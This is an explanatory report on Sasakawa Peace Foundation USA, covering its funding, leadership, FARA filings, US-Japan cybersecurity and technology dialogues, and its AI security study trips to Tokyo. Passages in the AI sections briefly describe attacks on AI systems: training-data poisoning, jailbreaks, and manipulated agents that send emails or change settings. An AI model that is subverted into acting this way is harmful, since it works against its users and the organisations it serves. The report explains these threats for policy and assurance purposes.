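# Sasakawa Peace Foundation USA and US-Japan Cooperation on AI and Emerging Technology

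## The foundation, its ties to Tokyo and its audience in Washington

Sasakawa Peace Foundation USA (Sasakawa USA) is a nonprofit organization in Washington, D.C., that works on relations between the United States and Japan. The two countries are allies under a treaty that commits the United States to defend Japan, where it keeps forces. The foundation hosts talks, supports study trips for legislators and their staff, holds events for American troops who have served in Japan, and publishes papers, mostly on security and diplomacy. Since 2021 it has also run the U.S.-Japan NEXT Alliance Initiative, a program of dialogue and research on technology, security and foreign policy. In 2024 the initiative began a series of meetings and papers on artificial intelligence called Allied on AI Assurance.

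AI takes up little of the foundation's calendar. Sasakawa USA's *Events* page lists 20 gatherings between March 25 and September 22, 2026, and only one of them, a June roundtable on AI alignment, was part of the initiative. The others include talks on the US midterm elections, fertilizer supply, Japan's Arctic policy and baseball.

### Status, leadership and money

The foundation is legally an American charity, exempt from tax under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Its *About Us* page describes it as non-partisan, with a mission to deepen understanding between the United States and Japan and strengthen their relationship. Databases differ on when it was founded. Grantable's entry, *Sasakawa Peace Foundation Usa Inc*, gives 1990, while Holdings' entry, *Sasakawa Peace Foundation USA*, gives 1992, which is also the year of its tax-exempt ruling.

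In 2014, Admiral Dennis Blair became chief executive and the first American to chair the board. According to Devex's *Sasakawa Peace Foundation USA (SPFUSA)* profile, he refocused the mission and enlarged the staff. James Zumwalt, a former ambassador, was chief executive from February 2017 to August 2019. Satohiro Akimoto, previously a senior vice president of the trading company Mitsubishi Corporation, joined in January 2019, succeeded Blair as chairman that October, and is still chairman and president.

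Akimoto is one of only three board members. The others are Ichiro Kabasawa, executive director of the Nippon Foundation, a large Japanese grantmaker, and Admiral Katsutoshi Kawano, a former head of the Joint Staff of Japan's Self-Defense Forces. Sasakawa USA's *Our Team* page lists 14 staff members, including Akimoto, and 23 fellows. All the fellows are non-resident, meaning they are affiliated with the foundation but do not work in its office.

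The foundation's tax returns give a fair idea of its size. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the *Sasakawa Peace Foundation Usa* page in ProPublica's database of nonprofit filings.

| Fiscal year ending March | Revenue | Of which contributions | Expenses | Net assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2.11 | 0.30 | 1.96 | 5.05 |
| 2015 | 4.64 | 3.01 | 4.84 | 4.73 |
| 2020 | 4.88 | 2.98 | 4.54 | 5.77 |
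| 2021 | 12.95 | 11.04 | 3.06 | 15.81 |
| 2022 | 3.30 | 1.62 | 3.16 | 15.97 |
| 2023 | 4.72 | 3.16 | 5.10 | 15.59 |
| 2024 | 4.43 | 2.87 | 4.97 | 15.10 |

In the year ending March 2021, unusually large contributions of $11 million nearly tripled the foundation's net assets. ProPublica's extract does not identify the donor. The NEXT Alliance Initiative began six months later, but nothing in the returns links it to the contributions. The foundation has since drawn slightly on its assets, spending $381,000 more than it took in during fiscal 2023 and $538,000 more in fiscal 2024.

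The foundation also made 11 grants worth $756,000, according to Grantable's data from its 2025 return. The grants database Impala lists Former Members of Congress, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Aspen Institute among recent recipients. The foundation is a small organization, with about $5 million a year to cover everything from receptions on military bases to AI policy papers.

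### The Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Tokyo

The similar name leads people to confuse Sasakawa USA with the Sasakawa Peace Foundation (SPF) in Tokyo, a separate and larger body. According to SPF material, it was founded in 1986 with endowments from the Nippon Foundation and Japan's motorboat racing industry. Sasakawa USA's treasurer, Eiji Sakai, is also SPF's executive director for general affairs, and Sasakawa USA's honorary advisor, Yohei Sasakawa, is honorary chair of the Nippon Foundation.

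The Sasakawa Peace Foundation (SPF) in Tokyo has funded the work of Sasakawa USA in Washington. *National Security and Japan-U.S. Program*, SPF's list of projects by year, shows Sasakawa USA carrying out projects in every fiscal year from 2013 to 2024. One of its four projects in 2014, the year Blair arrived, was "Development of the SPF-USA Think-Tank Function". From 2017 the same two projects recurred every year, one to enrich exchanges between the US Congress and Japan and the other to strengthen the relationship "from US Perspectives". SPF listed each as a single-year project, so it had to decide every year whether to renew them.

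SPF attaches no sums to these entries, so they don't show how much of the roughly $3 million that Sasakawa USA usually receives in contributions comes from Tokyo. SPF itself carries out all seven projects on the fiscal 2025 list. Its support for the Washington foundation may have ended, or SPF may now book that support under another heading.

SPF also runs its own technology talks, in the same unofficial formats that Sasakawa USA uses. In a Track 2 dialogue, people from different countries meet without serving officials, while a Track 1.5 dialogue includes officials. SPF plans both kinds of talks under its *Japan-U.S. Track 2 Policy Dialogue*, a three-year project that began in fiscal 2026 with a first budget of 44 million yen. The talks are to cover the alliance, with nuclear deterrence and advanced science and technology as special subjects. A companion project, the *Japan-US Network on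 Policy Research*, has a budget of 42 million yen and is run in partnership with the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank. SPF gives Sasakawa USA no role in either project, so a technology dialogue under the Sasakawa name may be SPF's alone.

### The NEXT Alliance Initiative

Sasakawa USA announced the launch of the NEXT Alliance Initiative in its September 2021 newsletter. According to *Sasakawa Peace Foundation USA supplements comms logistics discussions between US Japan*, an article from DVIDS, the US military's media service, the two governments already plan together and share information routinely, and the initiative was meant to give their policymakers and specialists more points of contact beyond those routines.

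Its work comes in three formats. Meetings in Sasakawa USA's *Bilateral Dialogue Series* are the shortest and most frequent. They are typically 90-minute lunches with about 20 participants, some of whom often join by video. A roundtable in June 2025, for example, included current and former officials, laboratory researchers, think tank scholars and engineers. A session like that is Track 1.5 because serving officials take part.

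Conferences take longer, and Sasakawa USA's *NEXT Alliance Conferences & Exchange* page describes their usual order: government briefings for the delegation, a two-day private workshop, then a public event where participants share the main points. The initiative held five conferences between fall 2022 and winter 2025, two in Annapolis, two in Tokyo and one in Washington. On study trips, the third format, the initiative takes a small group of experts from one country to meet counterparts in the other. Both trips it lists, in 2024 and 2025, went to Tokyo and dealt with AI security.

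AI was not a named part of the original plan. Sasakawa USA's *Research Areas* page lists four fields: economic security, digital transformation, defense cooperation and foreign policy. Economic security means protecting a country's technology, supply chains and infrastructure from coercion, theft or disruption, and the initiative applies the term to telecommunications, export controls, supply chains and support for innovation. Digital transformation covers data governance, digital currencies and cybersecurity, on which the initiative had held seven dialogues by March 2025. AI has no heading of its own, and the foundation files its AI roundtables under digital transformation and foreign policy, with some of the 2024 sessions also under economic security.

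Two further terms come from the AI series. AI assurance is testing and other evidence that an AI system is safe, secure and reliable enough for its use. AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and misalignment is the system's failure to do so. Assurance is broader, since a perfectly aligned system can still leak data or break down.

James Schoff was the initiative's only public face for more than its first four years. His background was in security policy. According to the National Committee on North Korea's profile *James L. Schoff*, he directed Asia-Pacific studies at the Institute for Foreign Policy Analysis in Massachusetts from 2003 to 2010, where his subjects included nuclear nonproliferation and extended deterrence (the American promise to protect allies with its own forces, including nuclear ones). He then spent two years in the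 Office of the Secretary of Defense as senior adviser for East Asia policy, working on strategic planning with Japan and South Korea. After that he spent nine years at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, where he directed the Japan program and, toward the end, wrote about US-Japan technology policy.

Sasakawa USA hired him as senior director in 2021. In fiscal 2024 it paid him $189,113, more than anyone on its payroll except Akimoto, which suggests that the initiative was important to the foundation.

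Schoff has since left that post. An event program for January 26, 2026 still gave his title as senior director of the initiative, but by May 5, when his paper on AI safety and national security came out, Sasakawa USA's *Commentary & Analysis* page listed him as a non-resident distinguished senior fellow. The foundation has not listed a successor among its staff. Dustin Hinkley, an associate program officer, is the contact for Sasakawa USA's *Alliance Digest*, the initiative's bi-weekly news summary. Schoff continued to write for the AI series, including the July 2026 paper on alignment, so the initiative's AI work seems to depend heavily on one person who is no longer on the staff.

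### Congress, the Diet and the armed forces

The foundation reaches American lawmakers through other programs. The oldest is the Congressional Study Group on Japan. Former Members of Congress, a non-partisan association, runs the group and dates it to 1993. Sasakawa USA has supported it since 2014. According to Sasakawa USA's *Congressional Study Group on Japan* page, the arrangement centers on two week-long trips to Japan each year, one for members of Congress and one for their chiefs of staff.

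In its June 2026 newsletter, the foundation reported a study trip for congressional chiefs of staff, who run members' offices and decide much of what reaches members' desks. It also reported briefings on AI and on a conflict over Taiwan. House rules require approval before a private sponsor pays for travel, so such trips leave a public record. In a letter of February 11, the House Committee on Ethics (2026) approved a week in Japan for an aide to Representative Austin Scott and named FMC and Sasakawa USA as joint sponsors.

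Some of the funding for this channel probably came from Tokyo. SPF listed congressional exchange as a project of Sasakawa USA through fiscal 2024, and Sasakawa USA makes grants to FMC.

Sasakawa USA also brings members of the Diet, Japan's parliament, to the United States each spring through its *U.S.-Japan Integrated Security Dialogue*. They meet privately with American lawmakers and policymakers and appear at a public program. Akira Amari, a former minister of economy, trade and industry whom the foundation calls "the champion of Japan's economic security strategy", led the delegations from 2022 to 2024. Technology was on the agenda before the AI series began. In a 2023 speech, Amari urged the Western democracies to keep their technological lead. The 2025 delegation went to Houston and Washington, and the 2026 delegation visited Silicon Valley and Washington from May 3 to 8.

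A third audience is the military. The Japan-U.S. Military Program (JUMP) holds panels, speeches and receptions for American service members and veterans, often on bases or at military colleges, and introduces them to Japanese officers. In April 2026, the foundation and APCSS, a US Defense Department center for security studies, co-hosted a meeting in Honolulu of former chiefs of Japan's Self-Defense Forces and former heads of US Indo-Pacific Command. APCSS's *Japan-U.S. Security Discussion* (2026) calls it the first meeting of its kind.

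The expert meetings bring together some 20 people who study, test or regulate the technology, while the legislative and military programs reach people with votes, budgets and commands. The foundation is well placed to carry ideas from the first group to the second. However, the guest lists are not evidence that it has done so, or that a congressional aide or an admiral has read a paper from the AI series.

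### Registration under FARA

Sasakawa USA is also registered as a foreign agent because of JUMP. The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who do certain kinds of work in the United States for a foreign government or other foreign principal to register, report their activities and payments, and label what they distribute. Sasakawa USA filed its registration exhibits with the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) on February 18, 2025. It listed the Embassy of Japan, and not SPF in Tokyo, as its only foreign principal and JUMP as its only activity.

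The foundation registered late. The first JUMP contract took effect on August 1, 2015, and the Act gives an agent ten days to register. In the exhibits, the foundation acknowledged that it had engaged in registrable activity before registering. It reported receiving $1,840,757 from the Embassy between September 2015 and April 2024 and passing $648,025 to partners, mainly the National Association of Japan-America Societies. The receipts averaged a little over $210,000 a year, about a twentieth of the foundation's usual revenue.

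The 2015 contract gave the Embassy a good deal of control over JUMP, the project it was funding. The foundation needed the Embassy's consent to change the project substantially, had to open its books on request, and could lose the funding on 90 days' notice. The foundation could not spend the money on propaganda or on attempts to influence legislation, but it kept the rights to any reports. The stated aim was to make Americans who had lived in Japan "more knowledgeable, and active, supporters of the relationship".

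The foundation has given conflicting answers on whether this is political activity, which the Act defines broadly enough to include an attempt to influence any section of the American public on relations with a foreign government. In 2025 it said yes, and its director of programs, Shoji (2025), explained in *Short Form Registration Statement* that the lunches and networking events were meant to encourage greater support for the alliance. Sasakawa USA's *Supplemental Statement* (2026), which covers the six months to February 28, 2026, said no, although the description of JUMP had hardly changed. In that period the Embassy paid $113,000, and the foundation spent $17,224 on events with Japan societies in Hawaii and New Orleans.

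In the 2026 statement, the foundation also answered no to a question about whether it had done anything on its own behalf that benefited the foreign principal. It had taken an AI delegation to Tokyo in December 2025, within the reporting period, so it evidently does not count such trips as a benefit to the Embassy. Its officers signed the statement under penalty of perjury, but the answer reflects the foundation's own reading of the law, not a finding by the Justice Department.

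On its Devex profile, the foundation describes itself as an "independent American non-profit". The FARA filings are consistent with that for the AI series, since they record no Embassy money or instructions for it. Independence from SPF and the Nippon Foundation is harder to judge, given who sits on the board and where the project funding came from. The filings help little with that question because they name only the Embassy.

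The military program and the AI work overlap in one handout. Sasakawa USA's *JUMP San Diego* (2026) and the programs filed with it carry a notice that the foundation distributes them "on behalf of the Embassy of Japan". One of these programs is for the January 26 panel at Marine Corps University in Quantico, Virginia, where Schoff spoke about turning US Forces Japan into a warfighting command. His biography in that handout mentions his 2024 paper on AI assurance. The notice does not apply to the paper, and the foundation has not registered the NEXT Alliance Initiative as work for the Embassy.

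## Cybersecurity, space and supply-chain technology

Sasakawa USA was working on cybersecurity a decade before it took up AI, at first through commissions of senior figures. In 2013 it set up a commission of policymakers and scholars to plan the alliance's future, together with SPF in Tokyo and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS's *U.S.-Japan Cooperation in Cybersecurity*, a background report for the commissioners, said that Japan had made significant progress over the previous few years but that cybersecurity was still a weak point for Japan and for the alliance.

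The later Trilateral Cyber Security Commission advised the United States, Japan and like-minded European countries on protecting their information networks. The foundation announced the commission's report in December 2019. The commission was especially worried about fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks, which it expected to become a dominant form of critical infrastructure. According to the text reproduced in Strategic Study India's *National Security Strategy for 5G* (2019), China was poised to dominate the market and could use its position to undermine its adversaries' security unless the democracies acted soon.

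Dennis Blair, by then the foundation's former chairman, followed with two essays in March 2020, written with Arthur Coviello, William Roth and Michael Chertoff, a former US secretary of homeland security. The first, *Immediate Change to Our 5G Strategy is Needed*, called for Washington to change course. CSIS had worried about Japan's weaknesses, but the second essay, *Follow Japan's Lead on IoT Security*, treated Japan as a model for securing the "internet of things", meaning cameras, appliances and other everyday devices with a network connection.

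### The cybersecurity dialogues

Through the NEXT Alliance Initiative, the foundation began doing this kind of work itself. At the initiative's first conference in Japan, in 2023, Schoff told DVIDS that the foundation was taking up traditional think tank activities "rather than just funding others to do that work".

The initiative's cybersecurity series, "Mapping the Future of US-Japan Cybersecurity Cooperation", grew out of an advisory workshop in 2022. Sasakawa USA's *Publications* page lists the workshop's summary under August 20, 2022, and the opening session's summary under October 8. The next session listed, on Japan's pending cybersecurity reforms, has a summary dated July 21, 2023. Program officer Erim Gulum and Schoff wrote all the summaries.

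The fifth dialogue, on May 14, 2024, drew up a "post summit roadmap", presumably for carrying out what President Joe Biden and Prime Minister Fumio Kishida had agreed in Washington the month before. Twenty specialists took part. The speakers included Mihoko Matsubara, chief cybersecurity strategist at the Japanese telecommunications company NTT. The published summary is dated December 3, 2023, five months before the event, which is evidently an error.

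On June 11, another 20 specialists discussed the cybersecurity workforce, with Andrew Herrmann among the speakers. The subject has since become more pressing in Japan. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan’s New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture*, Japan's economy ministry wants the domestic cybersecurity industry to grow from 900 billion yen to more than 3 trillion, and demand for skilled staff is likely to rise with it.

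By the seventh dialogue, on March 10, 2025, both countries had new leaders, Donald Trump and Shigeru Ishiba. About 19 people discussed how cooperation should adapt. Matsubara spoke again, having written for the foundation in January 2023 about why the two countries need to cooperate on cyber and data security to protect their economic security.

The dialogues were hybrid, but they were usually held at noon Washington time, which in May is 1 a.m. in Tokyo. Of the last three, only the workforce session, at 8 a.m., was at an hour when people in Japan could easily join.

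Sasakawa USA drew the participants in these three sessions from both governments, think tanks and the private sector. Kelly Primrose, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, reports that industry first took part in the governments' own U.S.-Japan Cyber Dialogue at its tenth meeting, in Tokyo, when more than 40 people from 24 American companies attended. The meeting took place after Japan passed its 2025 cybersecurity law. By then Sasakawa USA had been bringing officials and company staff together for at least a year, though its discussions were private and could not commit either government.

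The foundation's publications list has six summaries for the series, including one for the advisory workshop, so at least one of the seven dialogues has no summary there. The lasting product of the series is a set of maps, and the list has no closing paper of joint recommendations on cybersecurity.

### The mapping tool

The workshop's title had described the work as a "mapping project", and the foundation announced the tool in its newsletter in August 2024. It has three interactive diagrams of organizations: one for the United States, one for Japan's government and affiliated bodies, and one for Japanese bodies outside government.

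Sasakawa USA's *NEXT Alliance Mapping* page explains why the maps are needed. Specialists often know their own country's arrangements well, and perhaps their direct counterpart in the other government, but few know how that counterpart fits in with the other offices that have a say in policy. An American official who deals with one ministry in Tokyo could find it on the government map, look for the other agencies involved, and then use the non-governmental map to find organizations outside the state. A Japanese reader could do the same starting from a familiar American agency.

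Japanese readers have a harder time working out which American organizations handle cyber policy. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted ten departments, agencies and offices in the American delegation to one recent bilateral meeting on the subject, including the National Security Council staff, the FBI and the Federal Communications Commission. The foundation has not mapped American organizations outside government, although companies run much of the infrastructure that the policy is meant to protect.

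Maps like these also need updating. Japan's 2025 law provides for a new Cyber Council, which the tool could not have shown at its launch. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Japan's New Active Cyber Defense Law*, the council was inspired by the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, an American arrangement for government and companies to work together on threats in real time.

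### From pending reforms to the 2025 law

Chinese and North Korean attackers target Japan almost daily, according to CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains*, and shipbuilding, aerospace and manufacturing are among the main sectors under attack. In its December 2022 National Security Strategy, the government promised to raise Japan's cyber capabilities to the level of leading Western countries and to introduce "active cyber defense". Active cyber defense means acting against an attacker's systems to stop a serious attack, as well as protecting one's own.

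That promise was still waiting for legislation when the initiative discussed the pending reforms in 2023. The Diet passed the law in May 2025, two months after the seventh dialogue. The Diplomat (2025) set out its three parts in January, from the government's outline:

- Companies in 15 fields of critical infrastructure, including electricity, railways, finance and ports, must report cyberattacks to the government, which then advises them on limiting the damage.
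- The government may use information about communications that passes through Japanese telecommunications providers, including certain aspects of traffic between Japan and other countries.
- The authorities may break into an attacker's server and disable it.

The last of these goes furthest beyond ordinary defense, since the server may well be abroad. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law stresses that officials may act only under strict oversight, and only when necessary to prevent or limit a serious incident. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada is more worried, arguing that even a limited operation could provoke a diplomatic backlash or a wider conflict in cyberspace if the server is in China or Russia.

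The law turned what had been a goal at the time of the 2023 session into a set of legal duties and powers. The reform is very unlikely to have come from the dialogue, because the government had committed to the main idea about seven months before the session's summary appeared. The session gave American specialists an early look at a change that would affect how they work with Japan. The Center believes the law makes it easier for Japan to share intelligence and run joint cyber operations with its allies, so the American specialists had a practical interest in it.

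### Technology alliances, chips and supply chains

Sasakawa USA also commissioned essays on technology policy, and their writers took different positions. The Brookings Institution's *Economic Security in the Indo-Pacific* (2022) lists Matsubara, Schoff, Jun Kazeki of Japan's National Graduate Institute for Policy Studies and the China specialist Scott Kennedy as speakers on a November 7, 2022, panel moderated by Mireya Solís of Brookings. Within ten weeks of the panel, the foundation had published essays by Kazeki, Solís and Matsubara. Kazeki gave a Japanese view of a possible technology alliance, while Solís asked whether economic security was a "boon or bane" for the existing US-Japan alliance.

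Martijn Rasser, then a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the case for a technology alliance in *Pursuing a Technology Alliance: The T-14*, published in February 2023. An earlier report he co-wrote, CNAS (2020), argued that knowledge and capabilities are too dispersed for any country to manage alone. It called on the leading technological democracies to build a new structure for working together on research, supply chains, technical standards and export controls, and for countering illiberal uses of technology. Others had proposed similar groups under names such as "T10" and "T12", as CSIS's *Toward a T12* recounts. The number in each name refers to the number of members.

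The group's size matters because export controls are less effective when a buyer who is refused a machine by one country can get a similar one from another. A larger group can close more of these gaps, but it also has to persuade more governments, each with its own exporters to consider.

On March 4, 2024, the foundation and the University of Tokyo's Research Center for Advanced Science and Technology (RCAST) held a public symposium in Tokyo on how the US and Japanese governments could coordinate their policies for developing and protecting critical technologies. The initiative held a conference in Tokyo at about the same time, so the symposium was probably the conference's public session. The speakers came from the United States and had backgrounds in government, law, academia, think tanks and business.

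In its announcement, RCAST said the two countries now broadly agreed on the risks and needed to coordinate specific policies. It named subsidies, joint research, visa rules, export controls, cybersecurity and the screening of inbound and outbound investment. Subsidies and joint research help a country develop technology, while export controls and investment screening keep rivals from acquiring it, sometimes at a cost to the companies that would have sold it.

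Michael Frank, the founder of Seldon Strategies, criticized the American use of such controls two months later, in *Strategic Misalignments: Rethinking US Tactics in the Semiconductor Arena*. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China on October 7, 2022, reversing almost 30 years of trade policy. The first round fell short because, as CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* explains, Nvidia and other American designers kept selling China slightly slower chips that the US Commerce Department judged nearly as good for training AI models. Washington widened the rules in October 2023 and, after Frank's essay came out, again in December 2024 and January 2025.

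Supporters of controls can cite those revisions as evidence that the government is finding loopholes and closing them. Skeptics can cite them as evidence that suppliers keep adapting while the United States and its allies lose sales, and would add that Japan, a major producer of chipmaking equipment, has a lot to lose. Rasser's alliance would help with the loss of business to competitors in other member countries, but not with poorly targeted controls.

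Crystal Pryor, a senior fellow at the State University of New York at Albany, published *Forwards and Goalkeepers: Winning the (Advanced Technology) Game, or Simply Not Losing?* in October 2024. She compared policies that promote a country's own technology to soccer forwards, and policies that protect it to goalkeepers. A team needs both, but a goalkeeper can't win a match alone, and a government that spends most of its effort on keeping technology from China may neglect its own laboratories. Schoff and Mori (2020) had examined the same trade-off between restricting the flow of technology and encouraging innovation in *The US-Japan Alliance in an Age of Resurgent Techno-Nationalism*. They wrote it for SPF in Tokyo in April 2020, before Schoff joined Sasakawa USA.

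The foundation's papers on supply chains are more practical. In March 2022, Tomoko Tanaka-Makino, a visiting fellow, returned to 5G and argued that Japan and the United States could support secure networks worldwide by scaling up Open RAN, which lets a mobile operator combine radio equipment from different makers instead of depending on one supplier. A paper on submarine cable networks followed in April. In February 2023, Sam Baron, a non-resident scholar with the initiative, wrote that a new US-Japan supply chain task force could improve economic cooperation in Southeast Asia. In May 2024, Takeyasu Fujiki of Wakayama University discussed what supply chain agreements should and shouldn't do, using the American-led Indo-Pacific Economic Framework as a case study.

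### Space and military command

Sasakawa USA has published little on space. Its main publication on the subject is a summary, dated October 20, 2022, of a dialogue called "US-Japan Deterrence in the New Domains". The new domains are chiefly space and cyberspace, where the allies want to deter attacks on satellites and networks as they deter attacks on territory.

SPF in Tokyo ran a larger project with almost the same title in 2021 and 2022, and the two are easily confused. SPF's *Deterrence in the new domains* page describes a study of deterrence and of how to keep a clash from escalating, with a second-year budget of 12 million yen. The project's final report has a chapter on air and space power, another on Japanese and American cyber operations in a conflict over Taiwan, and an appendix on the project's scenario games. SPF lists the project as its own operation.

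Sasakawa USA put far more work into military command. Japanese and American forces would have to fight side by side without a common commander, unlike South Korean and American forces, which have had a combined wartime command for decades. The US headquarters in Japan will have no authority over Japan's new Joint Operations Command, and Schoff told the Atlantic Council that placing Japanese forces under American command was "legally and politically impossible". Japan and the United States have to find ways for the two headquarters to plan and act together.

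The initiative's task force on the subject first met on December 21, 2022, to discuss Japan's new defense strategy and options for closer planning. It reviewed its recommendations on December 13, 2023. Schoff, Gulum and Bloom (2025) wrote the final paper, *US-Japan “C3” Modernization*, where C3 stands for command, control and coordination. They write that the project took nearly two years and included six roundtables and two conferences. They also write that the Nippon Foundation supported the whole initiative, support that Sasakawa USA's tax returns do not show.

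Schoff and colleagues see it as a sign of success that command reform was at the top of the agenda when Biden and Kishida met in April 2024 and when the two countries' foreign and defense ministers met afterwards. The ministers' joint statement of July 2024 highlighted the need to modernize the alliance's command structures, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command.

But the governments had their own reasons. Japan was already planning to set up its Joint Operations Command by 2025. CSIS's *A Vital Next Step for the U.S.-Japan Alliance*, which Schoff co-wrote in early 2024, described that reform as long debated. Once Japan had a single headquarters for its forces, the United States would have needed to decide who would deal with it even without a task force in Washington.

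There is better evidence that the project reached other specialists. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, quoted the task force's finding that "a reexamination of US-Japan command relationships is needed urgently". The article used the finding to support a proposal that the United States set up an operational element in Japan to work daily with the Japanese joint headquarters.

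## AI security study trips to Tokyo, 2024 and 2025

The NEXT Alliance Initiative held two study trips to Tokyo, in July 2024 and December 2025. An official and researchers from three US government laboratories spoke at the first trip's public event, on disinformation and cyberattacks. The second trip's public event was about frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, and its guest speakers came from three nonprofits. Sasakawa USA wants its conferences and trips to produce "practical policy recommendations" as well as discussion, so the papers that followed are as important as the meetings.

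### Tokyo, July 2024

The two governments had put disinformation on the alliance's agenda three months before the first trip. When Biden and Kishida met in Washington on April 10, 2024, they agreed on about 70 items of cooperation. In *偽情報対策における日米協力の展望と課題*, a commentary on US-Japan cooperation against disinformation, Kuwahara (2024) highlights two of them, one on reducing the harm from AI-made content and one on countering foreign information manipulation. To reduce the harm from AI-made content, the governments planned to authenticate official material such as government documents, identify content that AI had made or altered, and cooperate on the research and technical standards needed for both.

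The first meeting that Sasakawa USA lists for the trip was a two-hour roundtable on July 18 about "AI Safety and Data Trust". The NEXT Alliance Initiative organized it with PwC Japan, the Japanese arm of the accounting and consulting network. About 18 American and Japanese specialists took part in three sessions. PwC Japan was a sensible partner for talks on assurance because accounting firms already check other companies' records, and checking their AI systems is a natural extension of that business.

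The next morning the initiative held a research exchange with Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a government research institute. According to Sasakawa USA, researchers from national laboratories and universities shared examples and results from their work on AI safety and security. The foundation does not name them in its entry, but the Americans presumably included the three laboratory researchers who spoke publicly that afternoon.

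Less than three weeks earlier, on July 1, the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, had opened an expert support center inside NICT. The center was the partnership's third, after those in Paris and Montreal. The Japanese government had proposed it partly to promote projects that would give policymakers evidence about generative AI, according to the ITU Association of Japan's *GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center* (2025).

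The symposium at RCAST, the University of Tokyo research center that had co-hosted the March event on critical technologies, was potentially much larger than either private meeting. The hall holds 172 people, admission was free, and the organizers provided interpretation between English and Japanese. Igata (2024), in *US-Japan AI Security*, the announcement by the RCAST lecturer who moderated, named four American panelists:

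- Amy Henninger, senior advisor and branch chief for advanced computing at the US Department of Homeland Security
- Maria Glenski, leader of the Foundational Data Science Group in the National Security Directorate at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory
- Edmon Begoli, director of the Center for AI Security Research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory
- Michael Goldman, an associate program leader in global security at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory

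The three laboratories belong to the US Department of Energy. They do basic science as well as security research, and Livermore also designs nuclear weapons. That spring, the agency that oversees the American nuclear weapons laboratories had signed a memorandum on scientific cooperation with Japan and South Korea. The memorandum gives Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia an official route to Japanese science but does not cover Oak Ridge or Pacific Northwest, so those two had more need of a privately organized trip.

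The symposium was about "adversarial AI", which the University of Tokyo's *US-Japan AI Security* (2024) defines as "AI with malicious intent or attacks against AI". This covers two different problems. In the first, someone uses a working AI system to do harm, for example by producing fake news reports or helping to break into a network. In the second, someone attacks the AI system itself. An attacker might slip false examples into its training data so that it learns something wrong, or word a request so that a chatbot breaks its own rules, which is known as a jailbreak.

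The remedies differ as well. Labeling AI-made images doesn't protect a model from corrupted training data, and hardening a chatbot against jailbreaks won't stop propagandists who run their own model. The governments' April pledge on AI-made content dealt with the first problem. The laboratories could help with both, and Oak Ridge had a center for AI security.

Henninger was to represent the officials who develop policy for promoting and regulating AI. The laboratory researchers were to introduce the latest American AI technology and explore its risks and opportunities for society. The panel was to discuss how to deal with AI-generated disinformation and cyberattacks, how far governments should promote or regulate AI, and how Japan and the United States might cooperate. All four panelists were American, so the symposium mainly brought American expertise to a Japanese audience. The exchange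 at NICT was better suited to mutual learning.

### The October 2024 paper

Eleven weeks later, on October 4, 2024, Sasakawa USA published Schoff's paper *Allied on AI Assurance: Technology to Enhance AI Security & Safety*. The foundation uses the same title for the meetings with PwC Japan and NICT, so the paper almost certainly came out of the trip.

The entry in Sasakawa USA's list of publications gives the paper's title, its date, and the author's name and post, but no summary of findings or recommendations. It names Schoff as the only author, with none of the laboratory researchers. A Japanese official could therefore take the paper as the view of an experienced alliance specialist who attended the meetings, but not as advice from Livermore, Oak Ridge or Pacific Northwest.

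### Tokyo, December 2025

The second trip's symposium took place on December 12, 2025, in the same hall with the same moderator. Schoff gave the opening remarks, and three Americans spoke after him.

Dimitri Kusnezov had been under secretary for science and technology at Homeland Security, the department that sent Henninger in 2024. By the time of the symposium he was a vice president at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to prevent nuclear and biological disasters. Marissa Dotter was lead AI engineer for trustworthy and secure AI at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government. She specialized in "threat-informed defense", in which engineers build protections against the methods that attackers are known to use. Matt Chessen was resident technical expert at a center on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence at RAND, a nonprofit research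 organization. He had worked for years on AI policy in the Indo-Pacific.

The organizers presented the event as a follow-up to the first symposium. The announcement, University of Tokyo's *The Next AI Security Challenge* (2025), says that disinformation made with AI "had only begun to surface in Japan" at the time. It says the threat has since grown more urgent in text, audio and video, while tensions around Japan have risen. The announcement gives no figures, and the organizers had an interest in showing that their first event was well timed. If they were right, the pledges of April 2024 had not kept up with the problem.

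For the second event, they wanted to look further ahead, to issues that would "soon become central". One was the arrival of agentic systems, which carry out a task in several steps instead of only answering a question. Agents make the older attack of tricking a chatbot into giving a bad answer more dangerous, because a tricked agent with access to email or a company network may send emails or change settings.

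The other was the convergence of AI with biotechnology, quantum computing, autonomous systems and advanced cyber infrastructure. The concern here is what AI lets people do in other fields. A model that helps a biologist design a useful protein might also help someone who intends harm, and a regulator who knows only AI or only biology could miss the danger. Kusnezov's employer works at this intersection.

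The panel was also to discuss what AI assurance must look like "in an era of adversarial manipulation". Ordinary testing shows how a system behaves when people use it as expected, so it is a poor guide to how the system behaves when someone tries to make it fail. Testers therefore have to attack the system themselves, and keep doing so as attackers find new methods.

The announcement does not mention misalignment, even though Chessen's center was concerned with artificial general intelligence. It describes risks from attackers, powerful combinations of technologies, and rules that no longer fit those technologies. The initiative took up misalignment in Washington six months later.

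There is little public information about the trip's other meetings. Sasakawa USA's *newsletter archive* lists the headline "NEXT Alliance AI Study Trip to Tokyo" for December 2025. But the initiative's list of past events, which has separate entries for the PwC Japan and NICT meetings of 2024, has none between a November 2025 roundtable and the one in June 2026. It is therefore unclear whether the second delegation also met NICT, companies or Japanese officials.

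### The May 2026 paper

On May 5, 2026, the foundation published another paper by Schoff, *Allied on AI Assurance: Technology and Policy to Enhance AI Safety and National Security*. It most likely came out of the December trip, since the initiative lists no other AI meeting between the trip and the paper, and the paper's title is plainly modeled on the 2024 title.

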